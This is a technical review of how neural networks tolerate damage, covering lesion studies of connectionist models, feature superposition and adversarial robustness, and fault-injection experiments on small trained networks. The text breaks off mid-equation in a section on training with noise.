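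As Plaut recounts, they removed units, removed connections or added noise to weights in different parts of the network. The damaged network sometimes settled on the wrong word, and these errors resembled the correct word in spelling, meaning or both more often than expected by chance. Lesions near the letter units produced more visual errors, such as "cot" for "cat", and lesions near the meaning units produced more semantic ones, such as "dog" for "cat", but almost every site produced both kinds. A single kind of error therefore reveals little about where the damage is.

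Performance in Plaut's version does not seem to fall roughly in proportion to the damage. Cutting 30 percent of one set of connections left only a fifth of the words correct. His scoring was strict. An output counted as correct only if its similarity to the right meaning was at least 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match, and it was clearly closer to that meaning than to any other word's. A more lenient measure would have shown a gentler decline, but a partly right meaning is of little use to a reader who needs the exact word.

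NETtalk, which Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg described in 1987, shows that gradual decline doesn't require clean-up. It learned to pronounce English text, with activity flowing in one direction from letters through 80 hidden units to speech sounds. Its weights had an average size of about 0.8, yet random changes of up to 0.5 in every weight had little effect, and larger changes reduced accuracy gradually. Unless the damage was too severe, NETtalk also relearned faster than it had first learned. Its tolerance shows that the weights did not need to be precise, though weight noise is a weak test of the code.

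Feedback can also spread damage to intact parts of a pattern. Farah and McClelland (1991), in *A Computational Model of Semantic Memory Impairment*, used this to explain why some patients lose most of their knowledge of living things but can still identify non-living ones. One such patient identified 6 percent of pictures of living things and 90 percent of pictures of non-living things. Their explanation does not require the obvious interpretation that the brain stores the two categories separately.

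Farah and McClelland instead divided their network's knowledge into visual and functional features. To set the proportions, they asked 42 students to underline descriptions of appearance or function in dictionary definitions. Visual descriptions outnumbered functional ones by 7.7 to 1 for living things and by 1.4 to 1 for non-living things. Damaging the visual units mainly impaired knowledge of living things, and damaging the functional units mainly impaired knowledge of non-living things, although no part of the network was reserved for either category.

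Damage to the visual units also impaired functional knowledge of living things, even though every functional unit was intact. The units of a pattern support one another, and a living thing's few functional features depend heavily on its many visual ones. When too many visual units are missing, the rest of the pattern gets too little support to become active. The feedback that repairs a pattern after light damage can therefore increase the loss after heavy damage.

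### Network size and the kind of damage

In 1978 the psychologist Charles Wood tested Lashley's ideas by damaging a small associative memory. Hinton and colleagues cite his results as similar to their own, because removing a unit tended to harm several items slightly. But Wood also found selective losses, as if different units were responsible for different items. Neuropsychologists call the clearest form of this a double dissociation, in which one lesion impairs task A but spares task B, and another does the reverse. They have often taken such results as evidence of separate modules.

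A simple example shows how a fully shared network can produce one. Suppose four input units store two items with the patterns

A = (0.9, 0.3, 0.3, 0.1) and B = (−0.3, 0.9, 0.1, −0.3).

The patterns are orthogonal, so the intact network recalls both perfectly, and every unit takes part in both. If the first unit is missing, A produces its own output at a strength of 0.19 and B's output at 0.27, so the wrong item dominates. B still produces its own output at 0.91. If the second unit is missing, A keeps 0.91 of its output and B keeps only 0.19. The units contribute so unevenly that the first serves almost as a module for A and the second almost as a module for B.

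In *Connectionist Neuropsychology* (2005), Bullinaria also attributes the apparent double dissociation in Wood's network largely to the network's very small size. In work published in 1995, he and Nick Chater had trained networks on mappings that contained both regular items and exceptions. After damage, small networks sometimes lost the regular items first and sometimes the exceptions. The double dissociations disappeared in larger networks, which consistently lost the exceptions first.

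This objection means that small demonstrations may understate how evenly a large network spreads its losses, because each unit in a small network matters too much. But making the network larger doesn't remove the disadvantage of exceptions, which comes from learning. Bullinaria gave a partly trained reading network further practice on single words and measured its error on "tint". Practice on "dint" reduced the error, practice on "pint" increased it, and practice on "comb" had little effect. Regular words reinforce one another in this way, so the network learns them more thoroughly and loses them only after more damage. Frequent words have a similar advantage. An average over all words can therefore decline smoothly while nearly all the early losses fall on rare exceptions.

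The dispute over modules is not settled. In *Double dissociations emerge in a “flat” attractor network*, Malharin and Magnuson (2023) recount a 1995 study in which Plaut damaged a single pathway at random and obtained selective losses of either abstract or concrete words. They report that double dissociations can also arise in a network without separate pathways. Bullinaria regards Plaut's result as consistent with his own and attributes the apparent conflict to different uses of the term. The practical lesson for experimenters is to report how much the results vary between lesions as well as their average.

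The location of damage can matter even when its extent is the same. Damage to both sides of the brain can be catastrophic when an equal amount on one side has little effect. In *Why Bilateral Damage Is Worse than Unilateral Damage to the Brain*, Schapiro, McClelland and colleagues reproduced this difference in a distributed network with attractors. It persisted in simpler networks without feedback, so clean-up can't be the whole explanation. Lashley's rule that how much tissue is lost matters more than where is at best an approximation, even for a network with a distributed code.

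Researchers also have to choose how to simulate damage. *On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks* (Guest, Caso and Cooper, 2020) lists five common methods: cutting connections, removing units, adding noise to weights, adding noise to activations, and shrinking all the weights by the same factor. Early studies suggested that the choice made little difference. Plaut and Shallice found that three kinds of damage produced equivalent deficits, and Bullinaria and Chater attributed the differences between five kinds to chance.

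Guest and colleagues found that this holds for some networks but not others. In a network that had learned the steps of making tea and coffee, every method of damage except shrinking the weights had much the same effect. In a network that had learned facts about animals and artefacts, cutting connections impaired naming for both, whereas adding noise to the weights impaired animals more. When they trained the same network on a different set of examples, cutting connections impaired artefacts more than animals.

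They traced much of the difference to how many features each item had. In one test they gave animals more active features than artefacts but removed the correlations between features. Animals then withstood cut connections better than artefacts did, while weight noise affected both about equally. This is plausibly because an item with more active features has more connections contributing to its output, so more remain after a random share is cut.

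Attractors were not the reason that the effect depended on the type of damage. In supplementary simulations, Guest and colleagues trained 600 networks without feedback on the animal and artefact examples, and the type of damage still determined which category suffered more. They also compared versions of another model with and without feedback and found no substantive difference in how the two broke down. In that model, severe damage reversed which category suffered more, but the reversal disappeared when the initial random weights ranged up to 0.10 instead of 0.01. Such sensitivity makes it risky to infer a general property of distributed codes from one trained network and one kind of lesion.

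### Making up for lost neurons at once

Clean-up pulls activity towards a memory, so it is of limited use for quantities that can take any value, such as the direction of a movement. David Barrett, Sophie Denève and Christian Machens described another form of compensation in *Optimal compensation for neuron loss* (2016). Their model neurons communicate by brief electrical pulses, or spikes. Each neuron has a fixed vector that gives the direction in which it moves the network's estimate of a signal. The estimate is the sum of these vectors, each multiplied by its neuron's firing rate.

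Each neuron's voltage tracks how much of the remaining error lies in its own direction, and the neuron fires when a spike would reduce that error. Its spike also inhibits other neurons that could have made the same correction. If the neuron dies, both its contribution and this inhibition disappear. The error then grows in its direction, so similar neurons reach their thresholds sooner and fire more often to compensate.

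This requires no learning or change of weights. The survivors restore the signal's strength, so even a readout with a fixed threshold continues to work, unlike in the averaging codes.

The limit arises because a neuron can't fire at a negative rate and so can push the estimate only in its own direction. The surviving neurons can therefore represent every signal only if their directions surround the origin, with no gap of 180 degrees or more. Barrett, Denève and Machens call the point at which compensation fails the recovery boundary.

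Eight neurons with directions 45 degrees apart in a plane illustrate this. If every second neuron dies, the largest gap is 90 degrees, and the remaining four can still represent any direction. If two neighbours die, the gap is 135 degrees. To represent a signal in the middle of it, the neurons on either side must each fire about 2.4 times as fast as each of the two lost neurons would have. If three neighbours die, the gap reaches 180 degrees, and no surviving neuron can contribute to a signal in its centre. Losing four alternate neurons is therefore less damaging than losing three adjacent ones.

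Real neurons also have a maximum firing rate, so compensation would fail somewhat before the gap reached 180 degrees. Until then the estimate stays nearly accurate as neurons die. After that, the errors are concentrated on signals that point into the gap. An experimenter who measured only the network's output could therefore easily overlook how little spare capacity remained, whereas measuring the surviving neurons would show their firing rates rising as that capacity ran out.

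## Representing more features than there are dimensions

Most of the codes described so far survive damage because they have more neurons or connections than they need. Feature superposition uses this spare capacity to represent more features of the input, which may leave the network little redundancy to compensate for failed neurons.

### How small networks learn to overlap features

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that ordinary training can produce feature superposition in very small networks. Each input is a list of *n* feature strengths. A feature's strength is zero with probability *S*, its sparsity, and is otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses this list **x** into a hidden layer of *m* neurons, fewer than *n*, and then tries to rebuild it:

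**h** = *W***x**

**x**′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ**h** + **b**)

Each column of *W* is the direction in which the layer represents one feature. The readout measures how far the layer's activity points in each feature's direction, adds a bias **b**, and applies the ReLU function, which turns negative numbers into 0. Training minimises the squared error of the rebuilt list, with errors on important features weighted more heavily.

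Suppose that only feature *i* is active, at strength 1, and all features are equally important. If *W*ᵢ is the direction for feature *i*, the error is

[1 − ReLU(*W*ᵢ·*W*ᵢ + *b*ᵢ)]² + Σ [ReLU(*W*ⱼ·*W*ᵢ + *b*ⱼ)]²,

where the sum covers all the other features *j*. The first term shrinks when the layer represents the active feature well. The second is interference. Without the ReLU, negative overlaps would cost as much as positive ones, and Elhage and colleagues explain that a purely linear network never gains by representing more features than it has neurons. The ReLU makes negative overlaps harmless as long as one feature is active at a time, and a negative bias can remove small positive ones.

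Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with five features of varying importance and a layer of two neurons. When the features were always active, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and ignored the rest. At 80 percent sparsity, it represented four features in two pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent, it represented all five as a pentagon, with neighbouring directions 72 degrees apart.

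In a pentagon of unit-length directions, a feature active at strength 1 produces a reading of 0.31 for each of its two neighbours and −0.81 for each of the other two features. The network can remove the neighbours' interference completely by lengthening the directions so that their squared length is 1.45 and setting every bias to −0.45. The active feature then still reads 1 and all the others read 0, but weak features read too low. A feature at strength 0.5 reads only 0.28, and one below strength 0.31 reads 0.

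### Removing a neuron from a packed layer

Suppose feature 1 points along the first neuron's axis and the second neuron fails. If the readout doesn't change, each feature keeps a share of its signal equal to the square of its unit-length direction's projection onto the first axis.

| Active feature, at strength 1 | Share of its signal that survives | Readings after the damage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Feature 1 reads 1 |
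| 2 | 0.10 | Every feature reads 0 |
| 3 | 0.65 | Features 3 and 4 both read 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.65 | Features 3 and 4 both read 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.10 | Every feature reads 0 |

A new readout couldn't repair this, because features 2 and 5 now have the same effect on the surviving neuron, and features 3 and 4 have the same effect as each other. If features also vary in strength, an activation of 0.31 times the maximum could come from feature 1 at low strength or from feature 2 at full strength, so the surviving neuron's activation shows only whether the active feature is one of 1, 2 and 5 or one of 3 and 4.

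Chance partly determines which features suffer. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating all the directions together leaves the intact network's output unchanged, so training does not determine the pentagon's orientation relative to the neurons. In the orientation used here, losing the first neuron instead of the second would erase feature 1 completely. A local code for two features would lose one and keep the other intact. The pentagon represents more features when the layer is whole, but two neurons provide almost nothing to average over, so packing in more features does not make degradation graceful here.

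Applying a ReLU to the hidden neurons as well makes it matter how features align with individual neurons. Elhage and colleagues trained such a network with ten features and five neurons. When each feature was active at most 4 percent of the time, the network represented each one with a different pair of neurons, using all ten possible pairs.

Suppose that both neurons in a pair contribute equally and only one feature is active at a time. An inactive feature that shares one neuron with the active feature receives half a signal, so the readout needs a threshold that suppresses half signals. But an active feature that has lost one of its two neurons to damage also receives half a signal, so the same threshold suppresses it. The table compares this code with a local code that gives each of five features its own neuron.

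| Neurons removed | Features that still register, pair code | Features that still register, local code |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 1 | 6 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 |

Losing one neuron removes 40 percent of the features from the pair code and only 20 percent from the local code. The pair code still represents more features than the local code until a second neuron fails. Whether the pair code looks fragile therefore depends on whether an experimenter measures the share of features that survive or their number.

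Unlike the pentagon, the pair code can recover from losing one neuron if the readout changes. Each of the four affected features now activates only one neuron, while the other six still activate two. A retrained readout could therefore tell all ten apart, using information that the original readout discards.

Training may also leave the most important features least protected against a single failure. Elhage and colleagues trained networks to compute the absolute values of 100 features with 40 neurons. At intermediate sparsity, the most important features tended to have neurons to themselves, while less important features shared neurons. In the simplest form of this computation, one neuron handles positive values of a feature and another handles negative ones. If the first neuron failed, the network would still give correct outputs for negative values but would return 0 for every positive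 one. An average over all 100 features could easily hide this error.

### Larger layers

Layers with more neurons can degrade more gradually when some neurons fail. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 400 features and 30 hidden neurons, and the features formed small shapes such as opposite pairs, triangles and pentagons, with different shapes at right angles to one another. The hidden layer had no ReLU, so nothing aligned these shapes with the neurons. If their orientation is random, each feature spreads over many neurons, as in the rotated code, and keeps about 1 − *q* of its signal when a random fraction *q* of the neurons fails.

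The damage also creates overlaps between directions that used to be at right angles. Each new overlap averages zero, with a variance of about *q*(1 − *q*)/*m*. For example, a layer of 30 neurons can hold 75 features arranged in 15 pentagons. If three neurons fail, a typical feature keeps 90 percent of its signal, and the new overlaps have a typical size of 0.05. The packing does not cause this graceful degradation, because a layer with just 30 features at right angles, in an equally random orientation, would keep the same share of its signal and develop overlaps of the same size.

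Packing does add one weakness, because it requires a negative bias. In the intact pentagon, a feature must have a strength above 0.31 to register. If the bias stays fixed while the signal shrinks, that minimum rises to 0.44 after 30 percent of the neurons fail and to 0.62 after half of them do. Once about 70 percent have failed, even a typical feature at full strength produces no reading. The right-angle layer needs no negative bias, so its weak features become fainter without disappearing. As with the averaging codes, lowering the threshold in step with the signal would avoid much of this loss.

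Damage can also disrupt an arrangement of features that suits the input. Elhage and colleagues trained a network with a ten-dimensional hidden layer on two sets of ten features, where all the features in a set were active or inactive together. Training placed the features in each set nearly at right angles to one another, so they hardly interfered. If one of the ten neurons failed, the remaining nine dimensions could not hold ten directions at right angles. Features that are always active together would then interfere with one another, and interference does the most harm between such features.

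### Packing competes with redundancy

The averaging argument shows how much safety packing costs. If a layer represents *d* features with random patterns, each active with probability *p*, about *dp* of them are active at once. The earlier ratio of signal to interference, for *n* neurons of which a fraction *q* has failed, is then roughly

√((1 − *q*)*n*/(*dp*)).

Multiplying the number of features by ten lowers the ratio of signal to interference as much as removing nine in ten neurons. A layer of 1,000 neurons with 10,000 features, each active 0.1 percent of the time, has a ratio of 10. With 100,000 such features, the ratio is 3.2 before any damage occurs. Training for accuracy alone favours adding a feature whenever it improves accuracy more than the extra interference reduces it. Such training therefore tends to use up the margin that would protect the network from damage, unless the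 task has too few useful features to fill the layer.

*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis et al., 2022) defines a feature's capacity as the fraction of a dimension it takes up in a layer. Each of the five features in the pentagon has a capacity of two fifths, for a total of two dimensions. A feature with a whole dimension to itself is free of interference. But if no dimension is left over, losing neurons still causes errors, as with the rotated code, because redundancy requires room that no other feature is using.

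The number of neurons a layer needs depends partly on how its features are read out. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) explain that a single linear map needs a number of neurons nearly proportional to the square of the number of active features to recover every combination of them. A method that searches for the sparsest explanation of the layer's activity needs a number that grows almost in direct proportion to the number of active features. A layer with no spare neurons under a linear readout may therefore still have some under a sparse one.

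Dropout offers a way to study the competition, because it makes neurons fail at random during training. Marshall and Kirchner (2024), in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, analysed it as noise in a communication channel. If each layer loses a fraction *D* of its neurons and the code has no redundancy, every layer destroys a fraction *D* of whatever information reaches it. After *N* layers, a network whose noiseless capacity is *C* can transmit only about

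*C*(1 − *D*)^*N*.

If the code is redundant enough for each layer to repair the losses of the previous one, the network can transmit about *C*(1 − *D*) however many layers it has. With 20 percent dropout and ten layers, the first formula gives 11 percent of the original capacity and the second gives 80 percent. The redundancy uses some capacity at the start but prevents further losses at each layer.

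Marshall and Kirchner argue that dropout favours codes in which neurons are polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several unrelated features. A code with one neuron per feature loses a feature whenever its neuron drops out, and a densely packed code has no redundancy to repair the loss. A polysemantic code can survive dropout if it spreads each feature over several neurons and leaves enough room between the patterns. Polysemantic neurons can therefore occur both in densely packed codes and in codes that protect against dropout, so finding them in a network doesn't show which kind of code it has.

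Marshall and Kirchner looked for redundancy in trained networks by measuring how the variance of a layer's activity was divided among independent directions. If a few directions account for most of the variance, the neurons' activities are strongly correlated, and some can be predicted from others. Higher dropout generally produced this pattern in their networks. An image network trained without dropout also showed some redundancy, mainly in its early and late layers. This is modest evidence that redundancy can arise without training for damage tolerance, but neighbouring pixels in images tend to be alike, so the early layers may have inherited their redundancy from the input.

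A more direct measurement of packing comes from Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*. They used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite a layer's activity as a combination of many candidate features, only a few of which are active at once. If feature *i* accounts for a share *p*ᵢ of the total activation, the effective number of features is

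*F* = exp(−Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ).

Four equally active features give *F* = 4. If one of them accounts for 70 percent of the activation and the others for 10 percent each, *F* is 2.6. The measure of superposition is *F* divided by the number of neurons. A value above 1 means the layer has more effective features than neurons.

Bereska and colleagues trained networks with hidden layers of 16 to 128 neurons on three tasks, each of which was to determine whether a group of four bits contained an odd number of ones. As they raised the dropout rate from 0 to 90 percent, the effective number of features fell by up to 50 percent. It fell sharply in narrow networks and less in wide ones.

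They propose that dropout forces each feature to occupy more neurons, which leaves room for fewer features. That fits the competition between packing and redundancy, and it would explain why wide networks lost less. However, accuracy fell along with the number of features, so heavy dropout may simply have prevented the networks from learning as much of the task, without making the remaining features better protected. Distinguishing the two explanations would require measuring how widely each remaining feature was spread, or removing neurons after training to see which features survived.

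In another experiment, Bereska and colleagues studied small transformers that reversed or sorted short sequences. One version of the reversal network had 45 dimensions but only about 12 effective features. When they squeezed its activity into fewer dimensions, performance began to fall once the number of dimensions dropped to about the number of effective features, and it eventually collapsed. They suggest that the features could not overlap because the task kept too many of them active at once. The compression used trained weights, which could preserve some parts of the activity over others, so random damage would probably reduce performance sooner. Still, the network tolerated compression because it had unused dimensions, which did not require feature superposition.

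### Perturbations that an attacker chooses

Most of the evidence linking feature superposition to robustness comes from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause an error. Unlike the loss of random neurons, such an alteration leaves every neuron working and is designed to do as much harm as possible.

A network can cope well with random interference and still be easy to attack, because an attacker can make many small changes add up. Suppose a feature overlaps with each of 100 others by either 0.1 or −0.1. An attacker who changes each of the others by 0.01, always in the direction that raises the first feature's reading, raises that reading by 0.1 in total. Changes of the same size with random signs mostly cancel, and typically shift the reading by only 0.01.

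The pentagon shows why vulnerability to attack should grow as more features are packed into each neuron. With unit-length directions, the weights from the five inputs to feature 1's reading are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. Their squares sum to 2.5, the number of features per neuron. Ignoring the ReLU, an attacker limited to input changes of a fixed length can therefore shift the reading √2.5 (about 1.6) times as far as in a network with directions at right angles.

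Elhage and colleagues tested how vulnerable their toy models were by calculating the most damaging input perturbations of up to a tenth of the average input's length. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. However, they increased superposition by making the features sparser, which also changed the test inputs.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, extended the experiment to networks with 100 features and 20 hidden neurons, using a more conventional attack. Vulnerability again rose with the number of features per dimension, but dipped markedly when the features formed opposite pairs. In such a pair, activating one feature can only lower the other's reading, which the ReLU stops at 0, so an attacker cannot use either feature to switch on the other. Gorton and Lewis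 conjecture from such results that the arrangement of the overlaps matters as well as their number.

They also tested the opposite direction using adversarial training, which includes attacked inputs among the training examples. This made the toy networks more robust and reduced the number of features per dimension, even at the same sparsity. This comparison is more informative than the first because the features keep the same statistics. But adversarial training also changes other properties of the weights, so the result doesn't prove that having fewer features per dimension made the networks more robust.

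Gorton and Lewis have weaker evidence from a realistic network. They could not count the true features in ResNet18, an image classifier, so they measured how accurately sparse autoencoders could rebuild the activity of its layers. The error was lower for more robust versions of the network, which they take as a sign of less superposition. The lower error might also mean that robust training simplified the activity in some other way. Shi and colleagues likewise object that untested confounds limit what this measure can show about the number of features or their interference.

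Shi and colleagues also describe experiments that Stevinson and colleagues published in 2026 on networks that pass an input through a narrow linear layer before classifying it. In these networks, one can calculate the most damaging perturbation from the directions that represent the classes. In the synthetic experiments, a standard attack method found perturbations almost parallel to the calculated ones. When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, the class directions became orthogonal and none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded.

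This is strong evidence that overlap can cause vulnerability, at least in networks with a bottleneck. But the final control widened the layer, so it did not test the effect of reducing overlap in the same narrow layer. The experiments on image networks were correlational. As the bottleneck became tighter, attacks matched the interference pattern more closely. Robustness to ordinary image corruption followed accuracy on clean images, while robustness to attacks stayed low throughout. Attacks and undesigned damage can therefore give different results even when both disturb the input.

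Bereska and colleagues found that adversarial training does not always reduce superposition, which is evidence against overlap being the main cause of vulnerability everywhere. They adversarially trained several kinds of image classifier and measured the effective number of features. The number rose on two-class tasks, to as much as twice its original value, but often fell on ten-class tasks, by up to 60 percent. Narrow networks tended to lose features and wide ones to gain them. In a ResNet-18, early layers lost up to half of their effective features, while the number in deep layers rose to as much as four times the original.

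They conclude that networks with spare capacity can add features for defence, while networks short of capacity have to drop some. However, the effective number of features also rises when activation spreads more evenly over the same features, so a higher value need not mean that a network has learned new ones. Even if it has, the features don't have to overlap if the layer still has free dimensions. The results therefore suggest that the number of features does not always fall, but they are weaker evidence about overlap.

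*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, a preprint from August 2026, tries to explain the cases in which superposition falls. Elimadi (2026) used the toy model with 100 features and 20 neurons and found that adversarial training made the network stop representing some features altogether. To find out which ones, he multiplied the values of 30 features by 6 and those of the other 70 by 0.2. The adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four sparsity levels he tested.

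The match is less impressive than it sounds, because an attack at these settings could change the input by at least 0.9, while the weak features never exceeded 0.2. An attacker could easily overwhelm any of them, and ignoring them added very little to the network's error. Elimadi had also restricted the experiments to a range of sparsity in which adversarial training was already known to drop more features than ordinary training. He reports that the dropped features also had more harmful interference, but this result is hard to interpret because his printed formula compares neurons instead of features. The experiment shows one plausible way for robust training to reduce packing, but it can't show how often this happens in real networks.

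### The missing damage experiment

Shi and colleagues conclude that superposition has not been shown to improve robustness in general. The evidence on perturbations chosen by an attacker mostly suggests that superposition reduces robustness, with exceptions that depend on the arrangement of features, the task and the width of the network. We can infer little about random damage from this evidence, because a code that averages out random losses can still contain many small overlaps that an attacker can exploit.

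None of these experiments removed neurons at random from trained networks while varying the amount of superposition. The toy model would suit such a test because the experimenter knows every feature and can record what happens to each one. Elhage and colleagues report that adding a penalty on the hidden neurons' total activity removes superposition from toy models but raises the error. This would allow comparisons between layers with and without superposition, using the same width and the same data. Changing the sparsity of the features would be a poor way to vary superposition because it would also change how many features interfere at once.

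The two layers would still differ in accuracy before any damage, so the experimenter would need to report both the share and the number of features that survived. The calculations for five neurons suggest that the packed layer could lose a larger share of its features to the first failure than the other layer and still represent more features. Testing each damaged layer with both its original readout and a retrained one would separate features that the damage had destroyed from surviving features that the old threshold missed.

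## Fault injection in small trained networks

Engineers began running damage experiments on trained networks around 1990 because they hoped to build networks in electronic hardware, where each unit or connection would be a physical component that could fail. Many of them assumed that such hardware would tolerate failures without backup parts. Their experiments showed that ordinary training often produces small networks that don't survive damage, though they didn't measure feature superposition.

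### How the test works

In a fault injection experiment, a researcher trains a network, forces one part of it to a wrong value, and measures the error with everything else unchanged. Repeating this for every part gives the average and worst loss. In *Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks*, Mehrotra, Mohan and Ranka (1994) studied faults in which units and weights dropped to zero, stuck at their maximum value, drifted towards zero or changed by a random percentage.

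Using more weights to compute each output can protect a network against one kind of fault while making it more vulnerable to another. In a CMAC network, a type invented by James Albus, the output is the sum of a fixed number of weights, which the input selects. Neighbouring inputs share most of their weights, so using more weights per input makes the network generalise more widely. In *Operational Fault Tolerance of CMAC Networks*, Carter, Rudolph and Nucci (1989) found that wider generalisation made the network less sensitive to lost weights but more sensitive to weights stuck at their maximum.

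A distributed code can protect a network well against the loss of a part, yet spread the signal from a part that is stuck on. Simple arithmetic suggests why. Suppose the correct output is 1, each input selects *C* equal weights, and each weight serves *C* neighbouring inputs. Losing a weight causes an error of 1/*C* on *C* inputs, so the squared errors add up to 1/*C*. Raising *C* from 10 to 40 cuts this total from 0.1 to 0.025. A weight stuck at a large maximum instead adds nearly that whole value to the output for each of its *C* inputs, so the same increase in *C* quadruples the total squared error.

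Testing parts one at a time can also miss a sudden failure that occurs only when several parts are lost. Suppose four units each contribute 0.25 to a reading that must exceed 0.6. The network survives the loss of any one unit, which leaves 0.75, but fails after losing any two, which leaves 0.5. Kulakov, Zwoliński and Reeve (2015), in *Fault Tolerance in Distributed Neural Computing*, warn that the effects of single faults can't simply be added and that performance may drop abruptly once the number of faults passes a threshold. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, since a network with 1,000 weights already has 499,500 pairs.

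Kulakov and colleagues also distinguish graceful degradation, in which a network may perform worse after damage, from fault tolerance, in which it must continue to work properly. Some of the disagreement in this literature comes from applying these two standards to similar results.

### Networks trained in the ordinary way

Mehrotra and colleagues found that losing a single unit could destroy the function of well-known networks from the 1986 PDP work. One was the encoder, which passes items through a hidden layer with as few units as possible. Fragility is unsurprising in a version with eight items and three hidden units, because the items use all eight on-off patterns and leave no spare capacity.

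Their other example was a network that detects whether a string of six bits is symmetric, meaning that it reads the same in both directions. Its two hidden units have weights of the same sizes but opposite signs. When the string is symmetric, the inputs to each hidden unit cancel and both units stay off. Otherwise, exactly one of them turns on and suppresses the answer "symmetric". Of the 64 possible strings, 56 are not symmetric, and each unit detects 28 of them. If one unit is stuck off, the network gets 28 strings wrong, whereas a network that always answered "not symmetric" would get only the eight symmetric strings wrong.

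Mehrotra and colleagues reported that even when they added hidden units and trained the larger network in the usual way, losing one unit was still catastrophic. Spare units protect a function only if they take over part of it, and ordinary training can leave them idle or give them a different role.

Pruning experiments suggest the same. In *Fault Tolerance of Pruned Multilayer Networks*, Segee and Carter (1991) set individual weights to zero in networks with one input and one output, and compared networks whose surplus parts had been pruned during training with unpruned ones. According to Kulakov and colleagues, pruning usually didn't reduce fault tolerance by much. If the surplus parts had been sharing the computation, removing them should have made the networks more sensitive to the loss of a remaining weight.

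Emmerson and Damper (1993), in *Determining and improving the fault tolerance of multilayer perceptrons*, studied networks whose signals pass in one direction through successive layers. They trained networks with various numbers of hidden units to recognise patterns, then damaged them and observed some graceful degradation. Segee and Carter (1994), in *Comparative fault tolerance of parallel distributed processing networks*, compared multilayer perceptrons with radial basis networks, whose hidden units each respond most strongly to inputs near a particular point. They concluded that such networks "are not inherently tolerant of the loss of processing elements", despite their resemblance to biological networks.

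### Piuri's case against intrinsic fault tolerance

In *Analysis of Fault Tolerance in Artificial Neural Networks*, Piuri (2001) set out to refute the idea that neural networks are intrinsically fault tolerant. He trained multilayer perceptrons to sort noisy patterns into six classes. Most had three layers and some had five, and they ranged from the fewest units that could do the task to about twice as many. He disturbed single weights, small groups of weights, and one or two whole units. Adding an error to the correct value and fixing the value permanently gave almost identical results.

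Faults in weights had very little effect, even when there were several. A single faulty unit, however, often caused large classification errors, even in networks with more units than the task required. Errors were high in the smallest networks, as Piuri expected, but also rose in some of the largest. The same faults had a greater effect on networks that he had stopped training early.

Weight and unit faults differ in their effects because of how activity spreads. A faulty weight changes the input to one unit, whose output may barely change. Piuri's units used an S-shaped function that levels off near −1 and +1. If a unit's input is 5 and a fault lowers it by 2, its output falls only from 0.99 to 0.91. If its input is 0, the same fault changes its output from 0 to −0.76. When a unit fails, the error reaches every unit in the next layer, and many of them may be on the steep part of the curve.

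Piuri notes that training could push units onto the flat parts of the curve, where they would mask more faults. This would require longer training and more precise weights, and still couldn't guarantee that every fault stayed within the flat region.

He also asked whether retraining could restore a network after a unit had failed. For the next layer to behave exactly as before, the surviving units must supply what the lost unit used to contribute on every pattern. If the lost unit was *j*, its activation on a pattern was *x*ⱼ, and its weight to unit *k* in the next layer was *w*ₖⱼ, the changes Δ*w*ₖₕ to the other units' weights must satisfy

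Σ Δ*w*ₖₕ*x*ₕ = *w*ₖⱼ*x*ⱼ

for every pattern, where the sum covers the surviving units *h*. With more patterns than survivors, there is usually no exact solution unless the lost unit's activation was always the same weighted sum of the other units' activations. Exact repair at the next layer therefore depends on redundancy that was already in the code. Later layers may still correct part of the remaining error, but Piuri found that retraining seldom removed it completely when a unit had failed. It almost completely repaired faults in weights. A faulty output unit was the hardest to repair, because no later layer could correct its answer.

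Piuri's results are strong evidence against assuming that a network will tolerate any single fault. They are weaker evidence against graceful degradation, because he required faults to be masked completely, while Rumelhart and McClelland's claim allows some loss of performance. He also writes that a fault in a distributed network affects the whole computation but generally doesn't destroy any part of it completely. The large errors after a single unit failed do count against their claim, since losing one unit in a small network should have done only modest damage if the computation had been spread evenly across the units.

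### Why ordinary training can leave the load uneven

Averaging protects a code only if its units contribute about evenly. Ordinary training doesn't ensure this, because its loss depends only on the units' total output. *A Theory of Fault-Tolerant Learning* (Wu, Wang and Grama, 2024) points out that two settings of a network's weights can compute the same function but differ in how well they tolerate faults.

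Suppose two hidden units are both active at strength 1, and the output, *w*₁ + *w*₂, should be 1. Both weights have the same effect on the error, so ordinary training adjusts them by the same amount at every step and the difference between them never changes.

| Starting weights | Trained weights | Output if the first unit fails | Output if the second unit fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and −0.1 | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
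| 2 and −2 | 2.5 and −1.5 | −1.5 | 2.5 |
| Any, with very slight weight decay | About 0.5 and 0.5 | About 0.5 | About 0.5 |

All three networks give the correct output when intact. With small starting weights, learning the task also spreads the load fairly evenly. With large starting weights, the network depends on two large contributions that partly cancel, and losing either one is worse than losing all the contributions. This may be one reason Segee found in his dissertation that well-chosen initial conditions measurably improved fault tolerance.

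The last row shows the effect of weight decay, which adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights. Two weights of 0.5 have a smaller sum of squares than any other pair that adds to 1, so even a slight penalty eventually makes the two weights equal. Mehrotra and colleagues improved fault tolerance similarly, by changing the learning rule to penalise large weights. They also developed a procedure that deletes units that contribute nothing to fault tolerance and adds new ones where they will help.

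### Training with noise and faults

Adding noise to the weights during training creates a comparable penalty automatically. Suppose the output *y* is a sum of contributions *c*ᵢ, each being a hidden unit's activation times its outgoing weight. At every training step, each weight is multiplied by 1 + *ε*ᵢ, where the *ε*ᵢ are independent random numbers with mean zero and variance *σ*². The output becomes

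*y* + Σ *ε*ᵢ*c*ᵢ.

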